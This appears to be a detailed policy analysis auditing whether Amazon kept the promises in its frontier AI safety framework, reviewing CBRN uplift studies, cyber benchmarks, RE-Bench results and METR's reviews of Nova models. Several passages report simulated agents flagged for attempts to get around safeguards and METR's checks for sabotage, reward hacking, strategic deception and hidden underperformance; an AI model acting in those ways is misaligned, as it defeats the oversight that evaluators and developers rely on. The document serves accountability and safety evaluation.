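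Nova Act also raises the question of whether tests of one model can stand in for tests of another. Act is a service that carries out tasks in a web browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. Poccia's launch post for Nova 2 Lite on the AWS News Blog linked to an announcement of Act's general release among that day's launches. Act runs on a custom version of Nova 2 Lite that Amazon trained further with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. In January, Krishna and colleagues wrote that the Nova 2 Lite evaluations were "also indicative" of the model behind Act. That sentence appears to be all Amazon has published about Act under the framework.

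The inference is reasonable for CBRN risks. Training a model to fill in web forms is unlikely to teach it virology, so Lite's results on weapons-related knowledge should carry over fairly well. The inference is much weaker for cyberattacks. Krishna and colleagues found that Lite could often recognise a software flaw but struggled to build a working attack from it, and that it did better with step-by-step guidance. Training a model to finish long tasks in a browser could improve the skill Lite lacked, and many attacks go through websites. Further training can also weaken a model's refusals, a danger the framework mentions for training done by customers.

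"Indicative" is a fair word for this kind of evidence, and Amazon did not claim to have tested Act's model. But if the extra training made the model much better at completing tasks on its own, then by the reasoning behind promise 2, Amazon should at least have repeated the cyber tests. It may have done so without publishing the results.

Promise 9 is therefore rated "partly kept". Amazon published information on launch day for Premier, Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni, with detailed results for the two that went on general sale. It appears not to have done so for its speech models, or for Act until eight weeks later, and then only in one sentence. The rating would rise to "kept" if Amazon had put framework verdicts for those models in documents dated to their launches. It would also rise if "frontier model" excluded them, but that would require a narrower definition than Amazon's staff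 have used.

### The review due in February 2026

The first yearly review under promise 10 was due by February 2026. The only version of the framework found so far is the original from February 2025. Krishna and colleagues cited that version in late January 2026, so Amazon was still using it a few weeks before the deadline.

Amazon may still have done the review, since its executives could have met and decided to leave the text unchanged. That would satisfy the promise, and Amazon did not commit to announcing the review. Promise 10 is therefore rated "cannot be checked from outside". A dated line on the framework's web page saying that Amazon had reviewed it would be enough to change the rating.

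There are signs that the framework needed an update. The Nova 2 Lite paper in one passage describes the cyber threshold as help for "a non-expert", while the framework sets it at help for a moderately skilled person. The paper uses the framework's wording elsewhere, so this was probably loose drafting, but it could lead testers to apply a threshold that is harder to reach. The framework also relies on protections that work only while Amazon runs the model, and Amazon gave up that control when it published Ergo's parameters. Amazon had promised to update the framework yearly and for "significant technological developments", and publishing a model's parameters significantly changes how a safety policy has to work.

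The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that five other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had revised their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Amazon's absence from that list is not evidence that it skipped its own review. Amazon can also argue that thresholds written in words go out of date more slowly than test scores, and that its framework has not yet failed because no Nova model has tested it to its limits. Amazon's next review is due by February 2027.

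### Whether any law makes the promise binding

Besides its own framework, Amazon has to take into account two newer sets of rules and one international reporting scheme. These differ greatly in how much they would help anyone hold Amazon to its commitments.

The OECD's Hiroshima scheme has the least force, because participation is voluntary and there is no fine for a poor answer. Amazon's October 2025 submission mostly referred readers to the framework and the Premier paper, and added little new information about either. But it did restate Amazon's commitments, including testing models during training and before release. Having restated them to an international body, Amazon will find it harder to argue later that the framework was only a statement of intent.

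The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Amazon signed in 2025, has more force. Signing is voluntary, but companies use the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding law. The code's safety chapter applies only to models the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", mainly those trained with very large amounts of computing power. For such a model, a signatory must have a safety framework and report on the model to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the largest models.

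If any Nova model falls under that chapter, the AI Office may have seen much more about Amazon's tests than the public has, because the reports go to that office. This would be a real check on Amazon, but it would not help outsiders. Amazon's published framework lacks the measurable risk tiers that the code asks for. Amazon may believe the chapter does not cover any Nova model, or it may rely on a separate European document that it has not made public.

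California's Senate Bill 53 comes closest to making promise 9 enforceable. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Covered developers must post a report on their website before they make a new frontier model available to third parties, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *California Enacts SB 53*. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of third parties, according to another law firm's summary, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They may put all this in a model card.

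These duties are stricter than Amazon's promise in several ways. The report must come before release, so a developer could not wait 56 or 68 days to publish it. It must include the results of assessments, although a summary could still be brief. A preview for Nova Forge customers would also count as a release, because those customers are third parties. Large developers must update their frameworks every year, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records that they must implement their frameworks as well as publish them, with civil penalties for violations.

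It is unclear whether the law covers Amazon. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. An analysis prepared for the California Assembly described its targets as developers that use "an extraordinarily high amount of compute power". Amazon's launch reports did not disclose how much computing power it used to train Premier or Nova 2, and models so far behind the leaders may well have fallen below the threshold. Amazon also has no readily findable page stating whether it considers itself covered or has published its framework to comply with the law.

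The law took effect in January 2026, after Amazon had launched Premier and the main Nova 2 models, so it could not have required launch reports for them. Nova 2.5 Sonic probably came later, but a speech model is unlikely to have needed enough computing power to be covered. Amazon released Ergo eleven months after the law took effect, and that model is much more likely to be covered. So far, the main pressure on Amazon to keep promise 9 for the Nova models has been the risk of public embarrassment.

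## Do the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests support Amazon's verdicts?

Amazon concluded that Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite, the two models it has reported on in detail, are both below the CBRN threshold. Amazon ran benchmarks of biological and chemical knowledge, and Nemesys Insights had experts grade either the model's answers or attack plans that people wrote with its help. The published evidence for Premier is thin and mostly about biology. The evidence for Nova 2 Lite is fuller, but it includes a radiological finding that is hard to reconcile with the verdict.

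### What the benchmarks measure

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The developers removed sensitive material before releasing the test, so it covers knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind. Amazon used 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry.

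ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench test whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. In ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions, the model reads a published procedure that contains a deliberate error and picks the correction that would make it work. BioLP-bench has 800 samples based on 11 procedures. The model has to find and correct the mistake without multiple-choice options, and a second language model grades the reply.

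The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which is about fixing virus experiments that have gone wrong, is difficult by design. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%.

Krishna and colleagues published scores on all of these tests for three Nova models.

| Benchmark | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% | 82% | Not given |
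| WMDP, chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% | Not given |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% | Not given |
| BioLP-bench | 11% | 23% | 24% | Not given |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% | 22.1% |

Nova 2 Lite can reason for a shorter or longer time before it answers, and its figures are the best of three settings.

The three models scored about the same on the biology half of WMDP, but Premier and Nova 2 Lite scored about twice as high as Pro on BioLP-bench and VCT, which test laboratory problem-solving. Amazon's older models had evidently learned most of the biology WMDP covers, so its scores are no longer much help in judging whether a new model is more dangerous. The laboratory tests are more informative, and on those Nova 2 Lite, a cheap model, matched Premier, Amazon's flagship seven months earlier.

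Small gaps in the table mean little. In its launch report on Premier, Amazon calculated margins of error for some general benchmarks, and the same formula gives the margin for Nova 2 Lite's ProtocolQA score:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{108}} \approx 9 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The one-point difference between Nova 2 Lite and Premier is a single question. Pro's 15-point deficit is probably real, especially since Pro also trailed on BioLP-bench and VCT.

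The virologists' average is the only human score in Amazon's two detailed papers. Without a human score for BioLP-bench, a reader can't tell whether 24% is alarming or harmless. In the July 2025 paper on Premier, Krishna and other Amazon staff instead compared it with leading models, noting that these generally score between 40% and 90% on tests of hazardous knowledge. Almost any competent model would fall within a range that wide. The comparison also has little to do with the threshold, which concerns what a person could do with the model's help.

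Amazon also showed the models images of 105 chemicals, some dangerous and some safe, to test whether they could recognise hazards and refuse when appropriate. Krishna and colleagues reported that Nova 2 Lite's accuracy was between Pro's and Premier's, and that it handled dangerous questions more safely than Premier. They gave no figures in the text for either result.

None of these benchmarks is dedicated to radiological or nuclear weapons, so Amazon could have learned little from them about the one area where Nemesys later found a problem.

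### Why the models outscored virologists

Premier scored 30% on VCT and Nova 2 Lite scored 29%, both above the average for expert virologists. The most likely reason is that the test covers many specialities, and a language model has learned from texts about all of them, while a virologist knows only a few viruses and techniques very well.

The scores show that "expert-level" instruction, one of the conditions in Amazon's CBRN threshold, realistically describes what these models can offer on some questions. On problems like those in the test, Premier would give a beginner a correct answer more often than an average virologist would.

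But Premier was still wrong on 70% of the questions, and a beginner would struggle to tell which answers were wrong. The errors also add up. If someone met five such problems in a row and Premier had a 30% chance of solving each, the chance of getting all five right would be

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.24\%,$$

or about 1 in 400. The real odds would be better than that, because the test uses unusually hard questions and a user can ask again after a failure. Even so, a model can beat the experts' average and be far from enabling anyone to "reliably" make a weapon.

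Experts disagree about how much harder it is to do laboratory work than to read about it. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) starts from the view that carrying out a dangerous biological design is much harder than describing it, especially for people without relevant expertise. Much of the skill is tacit and usually takes years of practice to acquire. The pilot had only ten participants, too few to settle the matter, although the results leaned towards the group with AI. A later trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models on its main measure, but a modest benefit on intermediate steps.

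Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and argue that language models can put into words much of what makes such projects succeed. Scale Labs, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley, found that non-experts with AI help consistently outperformed a group limited to internet search on complex biosecurity tasks, and outperformed trained experts on several benchmarks.

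The two sets of results are compatible, because Scale Labs studied work done on a computer and the other two studies took place in laboratories. Together they suggest that AI already gives novices a large advantage in computer-based work and, so far, a much smaller one in the laboratory. However, the laboratory trials used older models, and models are still improving. The VCT scores are therefore a good reason to run a careful study with people, but they do not show that either Nova model crossed the threshold.

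Amazon did not draw attention to the result. Krishna and colleagues gave the virologists' average when they described the test, but compared Nova 2 Lite's score only with those of earlier Nova models. Amazon's July 2025 paper did not include VCT, so readers did not learn until January 2026, nearly nine months after Premier's launch, that it had outscored the virologists.

### The 120 questions for Nova Premier

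For Premier, Nemesys wrote or chose 120 prompts to test whether the model could help someone carry out a biological attack. Half were about synthetic biology, and half were about microbiology and delivery systems. Nemesys left out any question that appeared word for word in WMDP, since Premier might have seen it in training. Three experts graded each response from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety, without seeing one another's grades or any identifying details.

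Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 prompts directly, including 44 that the experts had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond". The July 2025 paper reports this as a 61% false-negative rate.

The paper does not give the total number of prompts with that mark, but the two figures imply it. If a false negative is a direct answer to a prompt that Premier should have refused, then

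$$\frac{44}{0.61} \approx 72.$$

No other whole number gives 61% after rounding. This implies that experts wanted Premier to refuse about 72 of the 120 prompts, and that it refused or deflected only 28 of them. By the same arithmetic, Premier directly answered 34 of the other 48 prompts, or 71%. It was only slightly more cautious with the prompts that experts considered clearly off limits than with the rest.

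The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Their average risk score was 4.2, where lower is safer. Nemesys concluded that Premier "routinely displayed an emergent capability that is necessary but not sufficient" to breach the threshold for biological threats, which concerns whether a model could let a non-expert make and use a weapon.

That finding agrees with Amazon's verdict, since a model without sufficient ability is below the threshold. It does not support Amazon's further claim at launch that being below the threshold indicated that releasing Premier "does not pose an elevated security risk", because a model can make an attack somewhat easier without making it reliable. Accurate answers to 44 questions that experts wanted refused are some evidence of added risk, although much of the information may already have been public. Customers who read only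 the April report would not have known that Nemesys had found any worrying ability.

Amazon's verdict also covered more than the study did. All 120 prompts were about biology, and Nemesys limited its conclusion to biological threats. For the chemical, radiological and nuclear areas, Amazon relied on the chemistry benchmark and red teaming, and published no graded results from tests with people.

### Whether expert grading is an uplift study

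In its launch report, Amazon cited "uplift studies" with Nemesys as part of the CBRN evidence for Premier. Amazon's framework defines such studies as "controlled trials" of people with and without the model, but the 120-prompt exercise had no such groups. Experts judged the answers, but nobody tried to use them, and Nemesys did not measure how well people would have done with a search engine.

A 2026 survey of past uplift research, written by Amazon and Nemesys staff, classifies the Premier work in much the same way, as three experts scoring 120 prompts with descriptive grading and no statistical comparison. Either Amazon used the term "uplift studies" loosely in April 2025 or it ran another study of Premier that it has never described.

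It also seems that Amazon was still working out how to apply its threshold when it launched Premier. The launch report says that the work with Nemesys was meant "to formalize capability thresholds and assessment metrics". This is sensible for a new framework, but it means that Amazon announced Premier was below the threshold while it was still deciding how to measure that.

In Amazon's defence, the framework lists uplift studies among its methods but does not commit the company to running one for every model. The July paper describes the Premier analysis as limited and exploratory. In that paper Amazon also promised more rigorous studies for later models, and it kept that promise with Nova 2 Lite.

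The later study also gives some indirect support to the verdict on Premier. The two models scored almost the same on the biology benchmarks, so if Nova 2 Lite gave people no material help with biological attacks, Premier probably didn't either. But the same reasoning raises a question about radiological weapons, because Amazon has published no uplift test of Premier in that area.

### The large study of Nova 2 Lite

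Krishna and colleagues described the study of Nova 2 Lite in one paragraph. They reported that nearly 800 people took part and that Nemesys found the model below the risk threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but not for uplift in planning radiological attacks, which harm people with radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

Six months later, Amazon and Nemesys staff published a much more detailed account of what may be the same study. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of an unnamed "pre-release frontier model". Several Amazon staff worked on both papers, both studies covered all four areas, and in both the only confirmed uplift was in the radiological area, where it was mainly scientific or technical.

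The participant counts do not match, however. Gupta and colleagues report 527, although the group sizes they list add up to 531. The January figure may include people whose work the researchers discarded, since Gupta and colleagues describe the 527 in their later paper as "usable", or it may refer to a different exercise. The unnamed model is probably Nova 2 Lite.

The test is an uplift study in the framework's sense. Gupta and colleagues recruited volunteers with a little relevant education, which in most areas meant at least one college-level course but no completed degree in the subject. Each volunteer received a profile of a fictional attacker that specified the weapon type, target and budget, and wrote a plan for the rest of the attack.

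Some volunteers had only a traditional search engine and others had the model from the start, and both groups worked for six hours. Another group wrote a plan with the search engine and then had four more hours on a second day to improve it with the model. The researchers could therefore measure how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch and how much it helped them improve an existing one.

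Amazon gave the comparison group a search engine, which made the test stricter than the framework requires. The threshold arguably allows a rival's chatbot instead, which would probably have made the uplift smaller.

At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Two judged the science, and two with backgrounds in fields such as terrorism research, the military or law enforcement judged the practical side. They scored each stage on measures such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success, and estimated whether the whole attack would work.

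Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it met three conditions on at least one measure.

- The improvement was statistically significant, after a correction for the number of comparisons.
- It was at least 10% of the measure's full range, so at least 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.
- It appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans.

They then checked whether the model gave expert-level help, whether it gave step-by-step scientific instruction, and whether the plans were reliable enough. For reliability, they compared the experts' estimates with how often real plots had succeeded. They would conclude that a model had provided uplift, as the safety frameworks use the term, only if all of these conditions held. The table shows the results, with the level needed to meet each reliability condition in brackets.

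| Area | Help rated expert-level or better | Material uplift | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | 19% | No | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | 26% | No | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

The nuclear weapons plans covered acquiring and moving material, so "delivering" refers to the material. The estimated chances show how good the plans written with the model were, not how much the model improved them.

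The model passed the test for expert-level help in all four areas, so that part of Amazon's threshold no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones, and the verdict depends on uplift and reliability.

### How much weight the results can bear

The biological result supports Amazon's verdict well. Biology was the area with the least sign of uplift, and technical experts thought that plans written with the model had only a 7% chance of delivering a weapon.

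The scoring makes the finding of no material uplift weaker than it looks. If the plans written with the model had an average 7% chance of success, they could not have shown the 10-point improvement that this measure required for material uplift in biological weapons, even if the plans written without it had scored zero. The researchers could still have found material uplift on other measures, such as the accuracy of each step, so the rule doesn't invalidate the result. But this measure would have missed an increase in the chance of a successful attack from 1% to 7%, which would matter a great deal.

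The reliability levels are also uneven because the researchers based them on the record of real plots. Three of 42 known radiological plots had led to use of the material, so the level was 7%. For biological plots it was 23 of 89, or 26%. To count as reliable, a biological plan therefore needed an estimated chance of success almost four times as high as a radiological plan did. The radiological plans, with an estimated 23% chance of success, would have missed the biological level by three percentage points.

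The radiological plans also had the highest estimated chance of delivery of any area, so a low threshold does not fully explain the finding. But with a low threshold, "exceeded the reliability threshold" means only that the plans did better than past plotters, which is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "reliable".

The volunteers only planned attacks, so the experts' estimates are projections, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. The estimates could make the model look more dangerous than it is, because a plan may fail in practice for reasons its graders cannot foresee. The time limit could make it look safer than it is, because the volunteers had hours and a real attacker might have months.

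It is also unclear whether the model's own refusals were switched off during the study. Krishna and colleagues said the chemical, biological and nuclear results confirmed "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems", which suggests at least some protections were on. If so, the study partly measured the safeguards, so it was not purely a maximal capability evaluation.

### Whether uplift in one area crosses the threshold

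A radiological weapon is one kind of CBRN weapon, and Amazon's threshold, as worded, does not require a model to be dangerous in all four areas or on average across them. Gupta and colleagues agree that "each domain must be evaluated independently". Amazon therefore needs to explain the word "overall" in its January verdict, and it has not done so.

A model crosses the threshold only if it provides uplift and makes success reliable. Amazon can fairly argue that a 23% chance of delivery, as estimated by experts who read a written plan, is not reliable success. It can add that Nemesys, not Amazon, concluded that Nova 2 Lite was below the threshold. On a strict reading of the framework, that verdict is defensible.

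Amazon's verdict is harder to defend if the 2026 paper is about Nova 2 Lite. Gupta and colleagues turned each part of the threshold into a test, and the radiological results met all of them. By their own rule, the model had reached the threshold in that area before Amazon added protections. Yet in a table comparing their study with earlier ones, they summarise the result as "Below threshold overall; radiological slightly above". That summary requires letting the three safer areas outweigh the radiological one, which the framework does not allow.

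On this reading, Amazon did not necessarily break its central promise, because it added safeguards. But promises 5 to 8, which cover safeguards and reports to senior leaders, would have applied to Nova 2 Lite. They did not apply because Amazon classed the model as below the threshold.

Amazon's two accounts of its response also differ. In January, Krishna and colleagues mentioned stronger filters and more monitoring. Gupta and colleagues add that Amazon trained the model on examples of the dangerous requests, updated its content moderation and repeated the tests, all before "broader deployment". They say the changed model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

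If both papers describe Nova 2 Lite, that suggests Amazon fixed the problem before it put the model on general sale, which is better for customers. It would also mean that Amazon knew about the radiological finding when it published its launch report and left it out.

### What Amazon and Nemesys have not published

Several facts that would settle these questions are still missing for Nova 2 Lite.

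- Amazon has not said whether the 2026 paper describes this model, or why the numbers of participants differ.
- In the only paper that names the model, Amazon gave no size for the radiological uplift and did not describe the comparison group.
- The January paper does not say when Nemesys tested Nova 2 Lite. Gupta and colleagues describe a study done before release, but that settles the timing only if both papers are about the same model.
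- Gupta and colleagues report the result of the repeat test in one sentence, without scores or the number of participants.
- Amazon has not explained how it turned four separate results into one "overall" verdict.

Amazon should not publish the attack plans, or details of which steps the model improved, because those would help an attacker. None of the missing facts is of that kind. Gupta and colleagues have already shown that group sizes, grading rules and results for each area can be published safely.

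Nemesys does not appear to have published its own account of either Nova study, or to have said in a document of its own whether it agrees with how Amazon described its findings on Premier and Nova 2 Lite. The closest source to the firm's own view is the 2026 paper that Ackerman, Wilson and two other Nemesys researchers wrote with Amazon's staff, which supports the claim that the model was below the threshold overall. Nemesys does publish research on testing methods. For example, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for bacterial threats.

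## Do the cyberattack and AI research tests support Amazon's verdicts?

Amazon concluded that Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite were also below the cyber and AI research thresholds. The evidence on AI research is convincing, because both models struggled with tasks much easier than the threshold describes, and METR read the records and agreed. The cyber verdicts are probably right too. But Amazon used its own staff for all the cyber tests it has described, published few results, and ran some of the Premier tests with the model's protections switched on.

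### Forty hacking challenges

The main cyber benchmark, *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), contains 40 challenges from four recent hacking competitions. In each one, the model must exploit a flaw in a practice system to retrieve a secret string called the flag. It types a command and reads the output before choosing the next one. The researchers graded each challenge's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

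Cybench has two modes. In unguided mode, the model gets only the task. In guided mode, it answers a series of questions that lead it through the challenge, and it succeeds if it correctly answers the last one, which asks for the flag.

Krishna and colleagues published percentages for three Nova models. Each challenge is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the percentages convert into whole numbers of tasks. With so few tasks, the scores need margins of error, but the formula Amazon uses for its general benchmarks breaks down here. For a score of 1 in 40 it gives a range that starts below zero. The Wilson interval copes better with small counts:

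$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the score, $n$ is 40, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Model | Solved unguided | 95% interval | Solved with guidance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 1 (2.5%) | 0.4% to 12.9% | 3 (7.5%) | 2.6% to 19.9% |
| Nova Premier | 1 (2.5%) | 0.4% to 12.9% | 3 (7.5%) | 2.6% to 19.9% |
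| Nova 2 Lite | 4 (10%) | 4.0% to 23.1% | 6 (15%) | 7.1% to 29.1% |

Krishna and colleagues described Nova 2 Lite's gain over Nova Pro as a "7.5% performance uplift", meaning 7.5 percentage points, or three more challenges in each mode. Readers could easily mistake this for a 7.5% relative increase, but the score doubled with guidance and quadrupled without it. "Uplift" is also confusing because in Amazon's framework it means how much a model helps a person.

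Three extra challenges could be luck. Suppose Nova 2 Lite solved everything that Pro solved and three more. Two equally capable models that differed on only three challenges would split them that unevenly with a probability of

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 25\%.$$

Another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, suggests that the improvement is real, however. It tests how well a model works at a computer's command line, which hackers also use. According to Amazon's Nova 2 launch report, Premier completed 9 of the 80 tasks (11.3%), Nova 2 Lite 26 (32.5%) and Nova 2 Pro 33 (41.3%). Pro is therefore probably better at hacking than Nova 2 Lite, but Amazon has not published a Cybench score for it.

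Even so, Nova 2 Lite performed at a low level. With guidance, it solved as many challenges as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in Zhang and colleagues' 2024 tests, and one fewer than GPT-4o. Its gains over Pro came mainly on challenges classed as "easy" or "very easy". Solutions to old competition problems often circulate online, so some may have been in the Nova models' training data, which would inflate their scores.

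Nova 2 Lite scored above 85% on two tests of security knowledge, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failures. In several challenges, it correctly identified the flaw but could not turn it into a working attack. This weakness supports Amazon's verdict because the cyber threshold requires help with both finding new flaws and automating their exploitation.

### Tests by Amazon's security staff

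Amazon's internal cybersecurity teams ran two kinds of test on Premier. In one, they tried over many exchanges with the model to write malicious software that security products would miss. In the other, they asked it to find serious flaws in versions of open-source programs from before the developers had fixed those flaws.

The second test was a good choice because the flaws were real, the testers could check the answers, and finding such flaws is half of what the threshold describes. But Krishna and other Amazon staff did not report how many flaws Premier found, how many people tested it or how long they spent. They wrote that the model "demonstrates capable guardrails" because it declined to help or a content filter intervened when the discussion turned to advanced techniques. This is evidence about Premier's protections, but the threshold concerns its abilities.

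For Nova 2 Lite, Amazon's testers used Hack The Box, a platform with practice networks for security training. They chose private exercises so the model could not have seen the solutions before. They connected it to a custom agent and tested it in three phases. The model first worked alone. Where it failed, they gave it extra context about the scenario. Finally, it assisted a person. This design is better than a single benchmark run because it shows how much more the model can do with each kind of help.

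Krishna and colleagues reported the result in three sentences. In cloud security, they found "marginal improvement (within 10% of human baseline)" on measures including efficiency and time saved. They concluded that the model did not materially help moderately skilled people find and exploit new high-value flaws.

The phrase in brackets most likely means that people with the model did at most 10% better than people without it, as the word "marginal" suggests. But it could also mean that the model came within 10% of human performance, which would be much more worrying.

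The paper also does not say who provided the human baseline. Amazon described its testers as expert red teams, but the threshold concerns people with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, who may gain more from a model's help than experts would. If experts provided the baseline, the study could have missed uplift for people at the threshold's skill level.

Hack The Box exercises also contain flaws that their designers planted, so they are a weak test of whether a model can find new flaws in widely used software. The paper on Nova 2 Lite does not mention a repeat of the test that Amazon ran with Premier on open-source programs. It also gives no result from a separate agent that Amazon set up to test whether the model could write malicious software.

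Amazon cited cyber "uplift studies" in the launch reports for both generations. The only hint of a comparison group in either detailed paper is the phrase "human baseline".

Instead, Amazon relied a good deal on comparing each model with earlier Nova models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this a relative capability assessment and gives the example of checking whether a new model scores consistently lower than another. A lower score is useful evidence of safety when testers have already shown that the older model is safe. But Nova 2 Lite scored higher than its predecessors, and Amazon launched Pro before the framework existed. The comparison therefore shows how fast Nova is improving, but gives little indication of how far it is from the threshold.

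### Research tasks from METR's benchmark

Amazon tested both models' research ability with RE-Bench, a benchmark from METR. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) set up seven open-ended machine-learning tasks and had 61 human experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at them. The experts scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%.

The AI agents that METR tested were fast but did not make good use of extra time. According to the conference version of *RE-Bench*, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts when each had two hours per task. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents at 32 hours.

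To reach Amazon's threshold, a model must replace human researchers entirely, which takes the kind of sustained work at which the agents fell behind. A model that does badly on RE-Bench is almost certainly below the threshold, but one that does well could still be far from it.

Amazon described both models' attempts at three of the jobs.

| Job | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a language model after someone has damaged the part that turns words into numbers | Worked out the model's structure, but submitted a version that crashed | Tried to copy the missing part from a smaller model, but the sizes did not match |
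| Speed up training code without changing the result | Made sensible changes; no final result reported | Changed the result at first, then found a valid solution by trial and error |
| Build a text-prediction model from a short list of permitted operations | Produced a working model about as good as the one it started with | Tried several designs but left out the training that a valid entry needed |

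Neither paper gives overall RE-Bench scores, so outsiders cannot compare the models with the human experts or with other companies' models. But the failures the papers describe, such as a system forgetting to train its model, still show well enough that these systems are not close to running a laboratory.

### Simulated research teams

Amazon also tested Premier in 100 rounds of simulation. In each round, a red-teaming agent invented a scenario, and several copies of Premier collaborated or competed to reach a research goal with realistic tools and incomplete information. A panel of AI judges rated their behaviour from −2 (clearly unsafe) to +2 (clearly safe). The judges looked for unsafe use of tools, attempts to get around safeguards and disregard for the simulation's rules.

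| | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|
| Agents whose behaviour the judges flagged | 17.4% | 32.2% |
| Scenarios with at least one flag | 33% | 56% |

Unlike the Cybench gains, this difference is too large to be chance. The gap between scenarios is 23 points, and its margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{100} + \frac{0.33 \times 0.67}{100}} \approx 13 \text{ points.}$$

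Krishna and other Amazon staff attributed the rise to Premier being capable of more complex interactions, which made it more likely to do something under pressure that the judges would flag. That is plausible, but Premier may also have been less careful than Pro. The figures cannot separate these explanations, because the judges rated how safely the agents behaved, not how well they did the research.

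Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and found that none of it crossed a threshold. This was almost inevitable, because all three thresholds describe abilities, not rule-breaking. A model's rate of flagged behaviour could rise from one generation to the next without triggering any duty under the framework. This is a gap, since Amazon warned in its July 2025 paper that automated research could become a route to covert sabotage if the systems are misaligned.

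In its April 2025 launch report on Premier, Amazon said its "AI research automation simulation tests" checked whether the model could plan and carry out new research by itself. If those were the same simulations, the July paper shows that Amazon scored them for something else.

Amazon has published no results from such tests for Nova 2 Lite. Krishna and colleagues listed "multi-agent stress tests" among their methods in the introduction, and Amazon's launch report said Nova 2 Lite, Pro and Omni had all gone through the simulations. But the section on AI research covers only RE-Bench and METR's review. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the rise from Pro to Premier continued, even though Nova 2 Lite uses tools better than Premier and a variant of it runs the browser service Nova Act.

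### What METR saw and concluded

METR reviewed Amazon's records for both models. For Premier, Amazon gave it the full transcripts of six RE-Bench runs and logs from the simulations.

METR rescored the six submissions by hand, after removing faults caused by the software that ran the model, and confirmed that each one either did not work or did materially worse than the reference solution. Doing worse than the reference is less damning than it sounds, because about three quarters of the human experts' attempts also fell short of it. Amazon did not say how many of the six did not work at all. METR also found no sign that refusals were masking Premier's ability, and it expected that more runs would almost certainly confirm the result.

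METR checked the simulation logs for early signs of sabotage, cheating to get a better score, or strategic deception, and found none. This is compatible with the judges' many flags if the flagged behaviour was minor. But Amazon gave METR "representative" logs, so METR may not have seen the worst cases.

According to Amazon's paraphrase, which is the only public account of the review, METR concluded that Premier had not crossed the AI research threshold and advised Amazon to retest the model from time to time as it changed.

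For Nova 2 Lite, Amazon published a five-sentence statement by METR. METR wrote that "overall, we believe" the model does not cross the AI research threshold. It said it relied mainly on RE-Bench transcripts and standard benchmark scores, all of which came from Amazon.

Amazon also gave METR two kinds of additional information. The first helped METR rule out "severe under-elicitation", meaning that the tests had drawn out far less than the model could do. The second put an upper limit on how long Amazon had used the model internally before releasing it. A model that could automate AI research would be dangerous inside the laboratory first, so a long period of internal use would mean that the danger had started well before the public review. METR said this information made it more confident that Amazon's results "do not severely underestimate" the current risk, which leaves room for a moderate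 underestimate.

Amazon's account doesn't suggest that METR ran the model itself in either case. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, but none from Amazon. The Nova reviews were much lighter than METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. For GPT-5, METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" as well, and Amazon's extra information about Nova 2 Lite seems to have served a similar purpose.

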